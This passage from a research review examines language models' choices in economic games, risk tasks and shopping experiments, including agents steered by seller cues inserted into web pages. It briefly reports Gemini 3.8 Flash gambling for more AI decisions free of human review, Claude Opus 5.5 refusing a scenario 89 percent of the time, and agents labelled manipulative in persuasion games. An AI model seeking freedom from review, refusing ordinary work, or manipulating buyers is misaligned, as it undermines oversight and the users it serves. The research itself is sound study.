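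Across the cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 percent of choices and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 percent. Affonso cites human averages of about 37 percent for prisoner's dilemmas, but those come from one-shot games, where people have less reason to cooperate than in repeated games. Models from the same developer often behaved alike. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated in 69 to 71.5 percent of choices, but Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

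Overall cooperation rates like these depend on the opponents. A tit-for-tat agent, which copies the other player's last move, cooperates in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates, but only in the first round with one who always defects. Affonso's nine larger models played only programmed opponents, while the 16 others also played each other. This complicates his claim that cooperation declined across generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, but the larger GPT-5.4, which faced a different set of opponents, cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

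How a model responds to the previous move is more informative:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano defects even after its opponents cooperate, so their behaviour clearly doesn't explain its low cooperation rate. More oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent), so an opponent could benefit from defecting against it.

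Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a purely selfish player defects. People still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro kept cooperating in more than half of its games until round nine and then always defected. Claude cooperated 56.9 percent of the time. Affonso takes this as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, although he acknowledges that it may just not apply this end-of-game logic.

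There is an even simpler explanation. Suppose Claude treats the last round like any other and keeps responding to the previous move. If a share q of its opponents cooperated in round nine, it should cooperate in round ten at a rate of

0.928q + 0.045(1 − q)

This equals 0.569 when q is about 0.59. So if about 59 percent of the opponents had cooperated in round nine, tit-for-tat would produce the observed figure, even if the agent had no special attachment to cooperation. To distinguish the explanations, an experimenter could look only at opponents who had just defected. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake should sometimes still cooperate with them in the last round, while an agent playing tit-for-tat should not.

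Another useful test is to change partners between rounds, which gives players little reason to cooperate. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated only 28.5 percent of the time when their partners changed every round, while several open models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. Open models generally cooperated more than people did, but the gap was especially large when partners changed. This suggests that the models respond too weakly to the change in incentives, which is a more serious mismatch than being too cooperative on average.

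### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement reflects differences between models. It is no longer safe to generalise that models are kinder than people, although early reviews of this literature often concluded that they are, and this held for GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma and for most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested. In the ultimatum game, the Anthropic models that Affonso tested offered 40 to 50 percent, compared with a human average of 40 percent, while OpenAI's newest models offered less than Anthropic's. In the trust games, Affonso's index of trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

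*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares 15 studies and finds that models differ from people in a consistent direction, being fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. But this description can cover opposite behaviours. The equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so a model that always cooperates and one that always defects would both fit it. Some of the studies in the paper's table also have no human participants to compare with.

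The narrow spread in models' choices has held up better. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100 percent of first rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of the last rounds. A group of people would be very unlikely to agree so completely. However, these games have only two options, so the spread is narrow only because the cooperation rates are so extreme.

It is harder to tell whether the weakness in coordination persists in newer models. Affonso found that coordination rates were similar across models, at 62 to 85 percent. But his coordination category includes matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so high scores do not show that newer models have learned to take turns.

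Two studies of the same model show that procedures matter too. In Ma's trials, Qwen2.5 7B reported impossible final amounts about 95 percent of the time. In the games of Cera Palatsi and colleagues, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the Nash equilibrium, and they also used it to check other models' reasoning for errors. The tasks differed, but so did the help the model received. Ma asked it to give the transfer and the final amounts in a fixed format without showing the calculation, while Cera Palatsi and colleagues let it reason at length and filtered out bad replies.

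Smaller changes can also shift the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* changed the format of a persona but not its content, and found significant differences in cooperation and payoffs. Reframing the rules also changed both. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had less effect, mostly shifting cooperation by under 10 percentage points. Two teams that describe the same person and game in different ways could therefore report different levels of cooperation.

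Results also conflict because the studies use different standards of comparison. Ma compared directions of effects with a literature review, Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared average rates with one experiment, and Gao and colleagues compared whole distributions. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, matched 8 of Ma's 12 directions and came closest to people in the Barcelona games. But in the dictator game that Zhang and colleagues used to study altruism, it gave away 46.4 percent, compared with about 28 percent for people.

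### When the code makes the choice

All of these comparisons assume that the language model made the choices, but in a working agent it may make only some of them. For *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) entered five agents in an online competition in August 2026. Over 15 days, the agents played 298,357 games and made 3,144,076 decisions. In the bargaining games, two players divided a sum by exchanging offers. In the negotiation games, they haggled over an object that each valued privately. In the persuasion games, a seller recommended products of varying quality to a buyer.

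Each agent first read the state of the game and selected a strategy. Some decisions came from fixed economic rules in the code, and others from Claude Sonnet 5, which the agents could call only a limited number of times. The code then checked that the proposed move was legal. If Claude was unavailable, the call limit had been reached or the proposed move was invalid, a fixed rule chose the move instead.

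If such an agent rejects an offer of 40 percent, Claude may have judged the offer unfair, or the code may contain a rule that rejects anything below 45 percent. Such a rule would produce the same rejection with any model, or with none. The record of moves does not show which of these happened, so the three million decisions cannot serve as a sample of Claude's preferences unless each one is traced to its source.

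The researchers also tested how much the code can do alone by comparing two versions of the agents' policy in 866 persuasion games. The new version used evidence from earlier in the game to pick a strategy, then assembled the seller's message from prepared clauses or used a formula to decide whether to buy. It involved no new prompt to a language model. On 3,215 turns, the agents computed both versions' moves before submitting one, and the moves differed on 1,851 turns, or 57.6 percent. The wording differed on about a third of all turns, and the action differed on just under a quarter.

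The new version scored 7.3 percentile points higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 15.0, so it may not have been an improvement. The difference in behaviour holds either way. A buyer who found the seller pushy would have been reacting to sentences a programmer had arranged in advance.

Labels for an agent's character can mislead for the same reason. Zhang, Yang and colleagues classified their agents' behaviour as "assertive" in 82.4 percent of negotiation games and "manipulative" in 8.4 percent of persuasion games. They say the labels describe observable moves, not personality. "Assertive" is also the default label when no other rule applies. These figures therefore don't show that Claude itself is assertive or manipulative at these rates. To test whether the conduct comes from the model, an evaluator could run the same harness with a different model, then the same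 model with a different harness, and see which change alters the moves.

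## Risk, consistency, bias and shopping choices

Many choices that people might leave to an agent involve no opponent or partner. An agent that buys groceries or picks an investment has to weigh price, quality and risk for its user. People want different things, so no single purchase is correct for everyone. But several purchases can be inconsistent with each other, and economists can measure how inconsistent they are.

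### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose an agent spends 10 dollars on two goods each time it shops. When they cost 1 and 2 dollars, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, or (2, 4). When they cost 2 and 1 dollars, it buys (4, 2). Each time, the other combination would have cost only 8 dollars, so the agent seems to prefer (2, 4) in the first case and (4, 2) in the second. No stable preferences explain both purchases if the agent likes having more of each good.

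The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function explains all of them. His critical cost efficiency index, the consistency score that Wang and colleagues used to compare answer formats, measures how serious the contradictions are. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method as shrinking the budgets until the contradictions disappear.

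In the example, the rejected bundle cost 8 dollars each time, out of a budget of 10. If both budgets shrink to 9 dollars, the agent can still afford the rejected bundle with money left over, so the contradiction remains. At 8 dollars, the rejected bundle uses up the whole budget, so the purchases no longer imply a strict preference either way and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, while an agent without contradictions scores 1.

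An agent can score 1 and still be inconsistent when a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out. Suppose that at prices of 1 and 2 dollars the agent spends 10 dollars on (2, 4) when (4, 3) would have cost the same. At prices of 2 and 1, it spends 11 dollars on (4, 3) when (2, 4) would have cost 8. These purchases break the axiom, but the index is still 1 because even the smallest cut in the budgets makes (4, 3) too expensive in the first case.

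A high score also does not show that the agent weighed its options. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model could have scored 1 by putting 50 of its 100 points into each account in every round, regardless of the exchange rates.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) calculated the index from 25 decisions in each of several domains, including risk and social preferences. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was more consistent than people, and its choices varied less. That model is now obsolete, but Wang and colleagues found that the newer GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored above the usual human range, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models may fall within it.

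The theory behind the index assumes a single agent choosing within explicit budgets, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. But a language model can act as a different customer in every conversation. If one persona buys (2, 4) and another buys (4, 2), neither has chosen inconsistently. *Revealed Rationality* therefore suggests keeping the role fixed within each batch of choices.

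### Sixteen questions about bias

An agent can be perfectly consistent and still misjudge probabilities. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models more broadly, using 16 questions that psychologists had used to document human biases. Six are about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten are about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The researchers asked 12 models, dating from 2022 to 2024, each question 100 times.

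One preference question has two versions. In the first, someone has just received 1,000 dollars and chooses between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing. In the second, they have received 2,000 dollars and choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues call this pair of answers human-like, and taking the sure amount both times rational. They put any other pair in a third category.

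The table counts the questions on which most of a model's answers were of one kind.

| Model | Preferences: human-like (of 6) | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Beliefs: rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These models gave more human-like answers about preferences than their predecessors did, and more rational answers about beliefs. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same way, although the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant. Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help models answer probability questions correctly.

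The scoring of preferences is open to question. Every option in the example is worth 1,500 dollars on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff is indifferent in both versions. For that person, any pair of answers is rational, including the "human-like" one. Recall may also explain part of the contrast. Textbooks print people's typical answers to the preference questions and the correct answers to the belief questions, so a model that had memorised them would produce the same pattern.

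A forecasting task reduces the second problem because the data are new. The program generates a series of numbers in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next one is 20. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.7 would say 35. People tend to overestimate ρ, especially when it is low. The models saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next two, then forecast again as new values arrived.

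GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made nearly unbiased forecasts one step ahead, while three models that the researchers class as smaller, including GPT-4o, overestimated ρ, as people do. The larger models also overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling the larger models the type of formula behind the series made even their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information does not affect people's forecasts.

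Attempts to correct the biases had mixed results. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. Asking it to be a real-world retail investor lowered the share for preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on beliefs.

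Bini and colleagues tried two longer prompts on three of the preference questions. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. A summary of research on human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29 points. The researchers attribute this drop to information overload. Another possibility is that the model repeated the typical human answers described in the summary, despite the instruction.

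### How much a loss counts

One of the 16 questions tests loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, represents it with a value function:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

Here λ measures loss aversion, while α and β determine how quickly extra gains and losses lose their effect. To estimate λ, an experimenter offers an even chance of winning X dollars or losing 100, and raises X until the person accepts. If α and β are both 1, and the person weighs the two outcomes equally, they accept once X is more than 100λ. Someone who starts accepting at 225 dollars therefore has a λ of 2.25. If α and β are both 0.9, the same behaviour gives a λ of 2.25^0.9, or about 2.07. Two studies that assume different values of α and β can therefore report different loss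 aversion for identical choices.

In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Yee and Sharma report a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) between 1.12 and 1.90 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with a human benchmark of 2.25. When the prompt described a loss-averse investor, λ rose to 3.0. The paper's eight experiments on different biases used 24,000 pairings of a simulated investor with an invented financial scenario.

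*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026), a longer paper, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Yee and Koh ran 100 simulated investors with each of six profiles. Their main analysis uses 19,200 of the 24,000 pairs, because they could not reliably extract the answers of one of the five models. The low figure of 1.12 comes from a "rational" profile of an analytical investor who decides by expected values. An investor who does exactly that has a λ of 1, so the result may reflect how well the models followed the profile more than how they treat losses without one.

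The profiles moved λ from half of the human benchmark to a third above it. This is useful for simulating investors with different attitudes, but a λ of 3.0 is not a measurement of any real person, and published human estimates range only from about 1.8 to 2.7.

Yee and Koh also measured the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The models' ratios were between 0.01 and 0.21, compared with 1.6 for people, and the researchers interpret the models' results as almost no effect. But human studies usually divide the rate of selling winners by the rate of selling losers, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. If Yee and Koh used the same ratio, even 0.21 would mean that the models were much quicker to sell losers than winners, a strong bias in the opposite direction.

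### Newer models and expected value

These results all come from older models. In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the organisation Rethink Priorities tested much newer ones on attitudes to risk in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They gave each model a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the safe option. A model that goes by the average payoff switches at about 9.5, because it gambles when offered 9 tokens and can take the sure amount from 10. A lower figure means the model avoids risk.

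Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Over the same generations, their answers became less sensitive to irrelevant changes such as the order of the options. Bini and colleagues had found that preferences became more human-like with each generation, but that trend does not seem to have continued, at least for simple gambles.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are stable because they choose by calculating expected value, which gives the same result however the question is phrased. To check this, they used two other language models to classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most older models had calculated it correctly but then gave the story more weight. Newer models more often ignored the story altogether. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because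 written reasoning can be misleading.

A model's attitude to risk can change with the size of the stakes. For gambles worth 10 dollars on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk. For gambles worth 10 million, it accepted a guaranteed amount about 8 percent below the average payoff to avoid the risk, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted one 24 percent below. An investor who tested Sonnet with small sums could therefore be surprised by its caution with large ones.

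Some models also chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens:

| Certainty equivalent, in tokens | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Opus 5 was the clearest exception to the trend. It strongly avoided risk in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios, including a choice between two sets of rules for an AI system. One set guaranteed that the system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. The other gave an even chance of 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 took the guaranteed 14 and explained that independence was not something to maximise. Gemini 3.8 Flash was offered a guaranteed 34 and took the gamble because the average of 45 was higher.

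Whether Opus 5's caution is a flaw depends on what its user wants. A teachers' pension fund may have good reason to trade some average return for certainty, and in a scenario about such a fund, even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini became strongly risk-averse. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the scenario about independence, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the safe option came first, so its refusals probably depended more on the prompt's text than on the decision.

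### What a fitted parameter means

A single number can summarise the choices of a model that always follows one rule, but fitting software also returns a best estimate for a model that follows none. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, encountered this problem with ten open models, most of them small. In dictator games, they estimated that the models were more averse to inequality than people usually are. In a job search, the models' choices were harder to reconcile with any stable preferences.

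In a job search of this kind, a worker receives one wage offer per period and either takes it for good or waits for another. The researcher infers the worker's patience, δ, which is the value today of a dollar in the next period. In a simplified example, offers of 60 and 100 are equally likely, and the worker earns nothing while waiting. Accepting 60 is worth 60 / (1 − δ). If V is the value of holding out for 100, then

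V = δ × (0.5 × 100 / (1 − δ) + 0.5 × V)

Solving for V and comparing the two values shows that the worker should accept 60 if δ is below 0.75 and wait if it is higher. If the low offer is 50 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.67.

Suppose a model refuses 60 in the first version but accepts 50 in the second. Refusing 60 requires a δ above 0.75, and accepting 50 requires one below 0.67. A fitting method that allows for random errors might give an estimate of about 0.71. But a worker with this δ would accept 60 and refuse 50, so this apparent measure of patience predicts the opposite of both choices the model made.

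Researchers who report a parameter should therefore also report how well it predicts choices that were not used to estimate it, and compare it with a simpler rule, such as always accepting. If the parameter predicts no better than the simple rule, its name is misleading. Cook and colleagues at least separate preferences from randomness in their estimates.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, propose checking the choices before interpreting the parameter. They note that the formula for picking a token is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, with the raw score of each token in the place of its utility. They plan to have models choose between two portfolios, A and B, and calculate

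V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is a portfolio's average return, σ its standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. Before estimating β, they check three things: that nearly all the probability falls on "A" and "B", that the model prefers a portfolio that is clearly better, and that a single ranking can explain its choices across menus. They have not yet reported results.

However, the identity concerns the utilities of tokens, and a model may favour the letter A whichever portfolio it labels, so Buchanan and Foster swap the labels. Suppose "A" scores 1.0 higher than "B" when it labels portfolio X, and still scores 0.2 higher when it labels the other portfolio. The preference for X is then (1.0 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, and the preference for the letter A is (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6.

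A parameter that fits well in one game may fail in another. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found more guilt and less envy in language models than in people, as Lu and colleagues later did with GPT-4o. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in Google's Gemma, which had a guilt parameter of 0.542 but accepted almost any positive offer in the ultimatum game.

These figures suggest that models dislike being ahead of others. But when *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide goods among several people, they favoured efficiency over equality. In one problem, 32.6 percent of people gave the only perfectly equal answer. GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Forecasts of these answers based on the guilt parameter would have been badly wrong.

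### Agents that shop

Shopping experiments record what an agent does on a web page instead of asking it about gambles. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built a program that changes an online shop's pages before the agent receives them. The program can change prices or add a sentence below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs, can click and scroll, and finishes by putting one product into the cart.

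The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. They combined 50 pairs of similar products with ten such sentences, or nudges, and added a nudge to the first product, the second or neither. They also had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same products. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of choosing a product.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
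|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to any of these features because it nearly always chose the product it viewed first, an effect of 88.8 points. Most of the other models seem to have compared ratings first and used price mainly when the ratings were equal. The size of the gap in price or rating mattered surprisingly little, since even small gaps were enough to shift the choice.

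Cherep and colleagues call these effects biases that exceed human susceptibility, which is too harsh for ratings and prices. If two products are equally good, a sensible shopper buys the cheaper one every time, which would appear in the table as an effect of 100 points. The two most influential nudges also contained information that would be useful if true. One said that the review site Wirecutter had picked the product as the best in its category, and the other offered a second item for free. In the human data, only the effect of nudges was statistically significant, so it is hard to say how many times more sensitive the agents were than people.

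The effect of order is harder to defend. With ratings and prices equal, most models favoured the product they viewed second, by as much as 50.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents also overreacted to information about the user. When they were told that the user values expert recommendations, they followed the expert nudge almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings, whereas a real customer who values expert opinion might still refuse to pay twice as much for a recommended product. They almost entirely ignored the nudge when told that the user distrusts experts.

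In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money a nudge is worth, which percentages cannot show. They ran 113,472 trials in October 2026 with seven models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. In each trial, a model saw two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, one of which came with an added sentence from the seller, called the cue. Across trials, they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 percent above the other's. The cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the cued product half the time. For example, if the model chooses it in 60 percent of trials at a 12 percent premium and in 40 percent at an 18 percent premium, the price-equivalent is 15 percent.

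Six of the cues won at least 95 percent of choices when prices were equal, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. For headphones that cost 100 dollars, the weakest of the six was worth 1.60 dollars and the strongest 21.40 dollars. Even a weak cue can therefore win nearly every choice when it only has to break a tie. This probably applies to some of the large effects that Cherep and colleagues found when they made ratings and prices equal.

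The ranking of cues can reverse depending on whether they are compared by choices won at equal prices or by price-equivalent. Writing that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, instead of that 1 in 10 returns it, won fewer choices at equal prices than "Only a few left in stock," but it had one of the highest price-equivalents. This can happen if the stock warning works on nearly every pair of products but stops working after a small price rise, while the statement about buyers fails on some pairs but keeps working after larger price rises on the rest. The price-equivalent is more useful to an agent's user, who pays the price difference.

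The figure does not measure what the model or its user is willing to pay, because the model has no money at stake and the prompt gives it neither a particular user nor a budget. The figure also depends on the products and their order. An agent that always picks the first product would choose the one with the cue half the time at any price, because the experimenters put it first in half of the trials. This would look like indifference to the cue, even though the agent had never compared the products. Buecheler and colleagues therefore check for order effects separately and describe their measure as specific to the model and the prompt.

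They also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each choice instead of text. Most cues had little effect on its choices, but the strongest claims about popularity, such as 100,000 previous customers, did change them. In related experiments without a seller, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that describing a purchase as a treat also made models more likely to choose the premium product.

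### From the laboratory to the task

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to the gap between the principles a language model states and what it chooses in a detailed scenario. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the size of this gap depends on how the experimenter asks. A choice between lotteries falls between stated and revealed preferences, because the model makes a choice but nothing happens afterwards. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives the choice a consequence by making 20 models carry out the tasks they choose, so a model that picks the longer version of a task has to do it.

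Few studies have directly tested whether measured preferences predict later actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, such as policies and countries. A utility ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted the others with 94.4 percent accuracy on average. But when the same rankings were used in behavioural experiments, the study reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. A model's preferences can therefore be coherent and predictable within one kind of question without guiding what it does elsewhere.

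*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games. No rounds follow, so a wrong prediction can't come from misjudging how far ahead the model plans. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. Errors about the partner's earnings and about environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

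Other results are more encouraging but less direct. Yee and Koh found a correlation of 0.42 between loss aversion in gambles and the disposition effect in portfolios. They pooled all six profiles, though, so the correlation could arise because a profile such as "loss-averse" changed both answers. In a simulated market, they also used an estimate of how strongly a model extrapolates from past trends, and the market produced price patterns like those of real markets. The simulated traders followed a formula and were not language models, so the result does not show that the model would trade that way.

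For several of the newest models, simple gambles did predict answers to more realistic questions. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 13 scenarios and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from their usual attitude to risk in only one, the pension fund, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine. Simple gambles are therefore a good guide to models that treat every scenario as arithmetic, but not to a model that takes the context into account. The scenarios were all written questions, and the researchers warn that the answers may not predict what an agent does when it can act.

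Neither shopping study measured its models' risk attitudes or consistency scores, so the studies cannot show whether these measures predict purchases. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An evaluator could measure a cue's price-equivalent in a plain text prompt, use it to forecast the price at which the agent will abandon the product on a real shop's website, and then let the agent shop there.

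## Experiments that look for the decision process

People are more likely to buy the expensive version of a product when they think of it as a treat, and language models show the same tendency. There are at least two possible explanations. Thinking of a treat might make a buyer give more weight to quality and less to price, or it might make every expensive option more appealing by the same amount. To tell these processes apart, researchers need to observe many purchases at different prices. They look for a behavioural signature, a pattern of choices that only one of the proposed processes would produce.

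Johnathan Sun, Andrei Shleifer and Yonatan Belinkov tested 12 models this way in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026). They took their predictions from a theory of human choice that Shleifer developed with Pedro Bordalo and other economists.

### Treats and errands

According to the theory, a shopper first puts a decision into a category by comparing it with past ones. Jam in an organic farm shop resembles earlier treats, while jam in a convenience store resembles earlier errands. The category then determines how much attention the shopper pays to price and quality. The value of a jar is

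u = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. A treat raises α_Q relative to α_P, and an errand lowers it.

Suppose a standard jar costs 3 dollars and has a quality score of 50, while a fancy jar costs 6 dollars and scores 70. On an errand, with α_Q = 0.1 and α_P = 1, the fancy jar's value relative to the standard one is 0.1 × 20 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the shopper buys the standard jar. For a treat, with α_Q = 0.15 and α_P = 0.5, its relative value is 0.15 × 20 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the shopper buys the fancy one.

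Another shopper keeps the errand weights but adds a bonus of 2.5 to the fancy jar when buying a treat. The relative value is again −1 + 2.5 = 1.5. If the fancy jar's price then rises by 2 dollars, the shopper whose attention has shifted still prefers it by 0.5, because price counts half as much for that shopper, but the shopper with the bonus now prefers the standard jar by 0.5.

To create the questions, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe and price five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury. GPT-5.4 scored the quality of the descriptions without being given the prices. Each question offered two neighbouring versions of a product, and the model answered A or B. Some questions began with only a neutral sentence, such as "I need a chef's knife." The others added one of five kinds of cue, each with a treat version and an errand version. For example, one kind had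 the shopper paying with a gift card (treat) or from a checking account (errand), and another had the shopper considering an upgrade (treat) or replacing a worn-out knife (errand). In further questions, the researchers raised the price of the better product in steps, up to double, or rewrote its description to change its quality. Each model in the full analysis answered about 140,000 questions.

The cues affected the models' choices in the same direction as people's. Every model chose the expensive product more often with treat cues than with errand cues, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a reward had the largest effect, and the gift card had the smallest. Without a cue, the models chose much as they did with treat cues, so the difference came mostly from errand cues reducing how often they chose the expensive product.

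To find out whether the models' attention had shifted, the researchers fitted this regression:

ℓ = β_H × T + β_R × log r + β_HR × T × log r + controls + error

Here ℓ is the log odds of choosing the expensive product, and T is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for an errand cue. In the price questions, r is the factor by which the researchers multiplied the expensive product's price. In the quality questions, r is the ratio of the two quality scores. The coefficient β_R measures how sensitive the model is to price or quality under an errand cue, β_H measures how much a treat cue shifts the model towards the expensive product overall, and β_HR measures how much the treat cue changes the model's sensitivity to price or quality.

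A fixed bonus would change only β_H. The theory predicts a positive β_HR for both price and quality, meaning that treats make the model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. If β_R is −2 and β_HR is 0.5 for price, doubling the price divides the odds by 4 for an errand but by only 2.8 for a treat, because the treat's price coefficient is −1.5.

The analysis covered ten models and five kinds of cue, which give 50 combinations. It left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because their developers do not provide the probabilities it needs. Both sensitivities moved as predicted in 26 percent of the combinations, only one did in 62 percent, and both moved the wrong way in 12 percent. If each sensitivity were equally likely to go up or down, about a quarter of the combinations would fit the theory by chance, so the 26 percent hardly supports it.

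The models still chose systematically. With both kinds of cue, all of them preferred lower prices and higher quality. Doubling the price ratio made them choose the expensive product 15 percentage points less often on average, and doubling the quality ratio made them choose it 44 points more often. The cues did change how sensitive the models were to price and quality, but the changes varied by model and cue. The cue about the type of shop page had the predicted effect in six of the ten models, while the cue about upgrading or replacing a product had the predicted effect in none.

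### Categories without the shift in attention

The results fit much better with the theory's other step, putting the decision into a category. Sun and colleagues tested this step in three ways on seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

After recent treats, people should be more likely to count their next purchase as a treat. To imitate this, the researchers put eight example problems with cues before a question without cues. They left out the answers to the examples so the models had no choices to copy. The models chose the expensive product 49 percent of the time when all eight examples were errands and 74 percent when all eight were treats.

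Cues should also matter less for products that clearly belong to one category. The effects were largest for products that GPT-5.4 had rated as between practical and pleasurable, and smaller for clearly practical products such as dish soap and clearly pleasurable ones such as watercolour paints. They were also larger when the model's choice without a cue was close to even. The pattern also appears in the log odds, which have no upper limit, so it is not just a result of nearly certain choices having little room to change.

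These results are consistent with the model using categories, but they could also occur without them. Eight paragraphs about treats could make a model favour expensive things even if it sorts nothing into categories, and the researchers acknowledge that other theories may make the same predictions.

More capable models were not consistently less swayed by context, although they should be if context sways people because their attention is limited. The largest Gemma model was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smallest, but the two larger Qwen models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce the effect of context, and increased it in two of the four.

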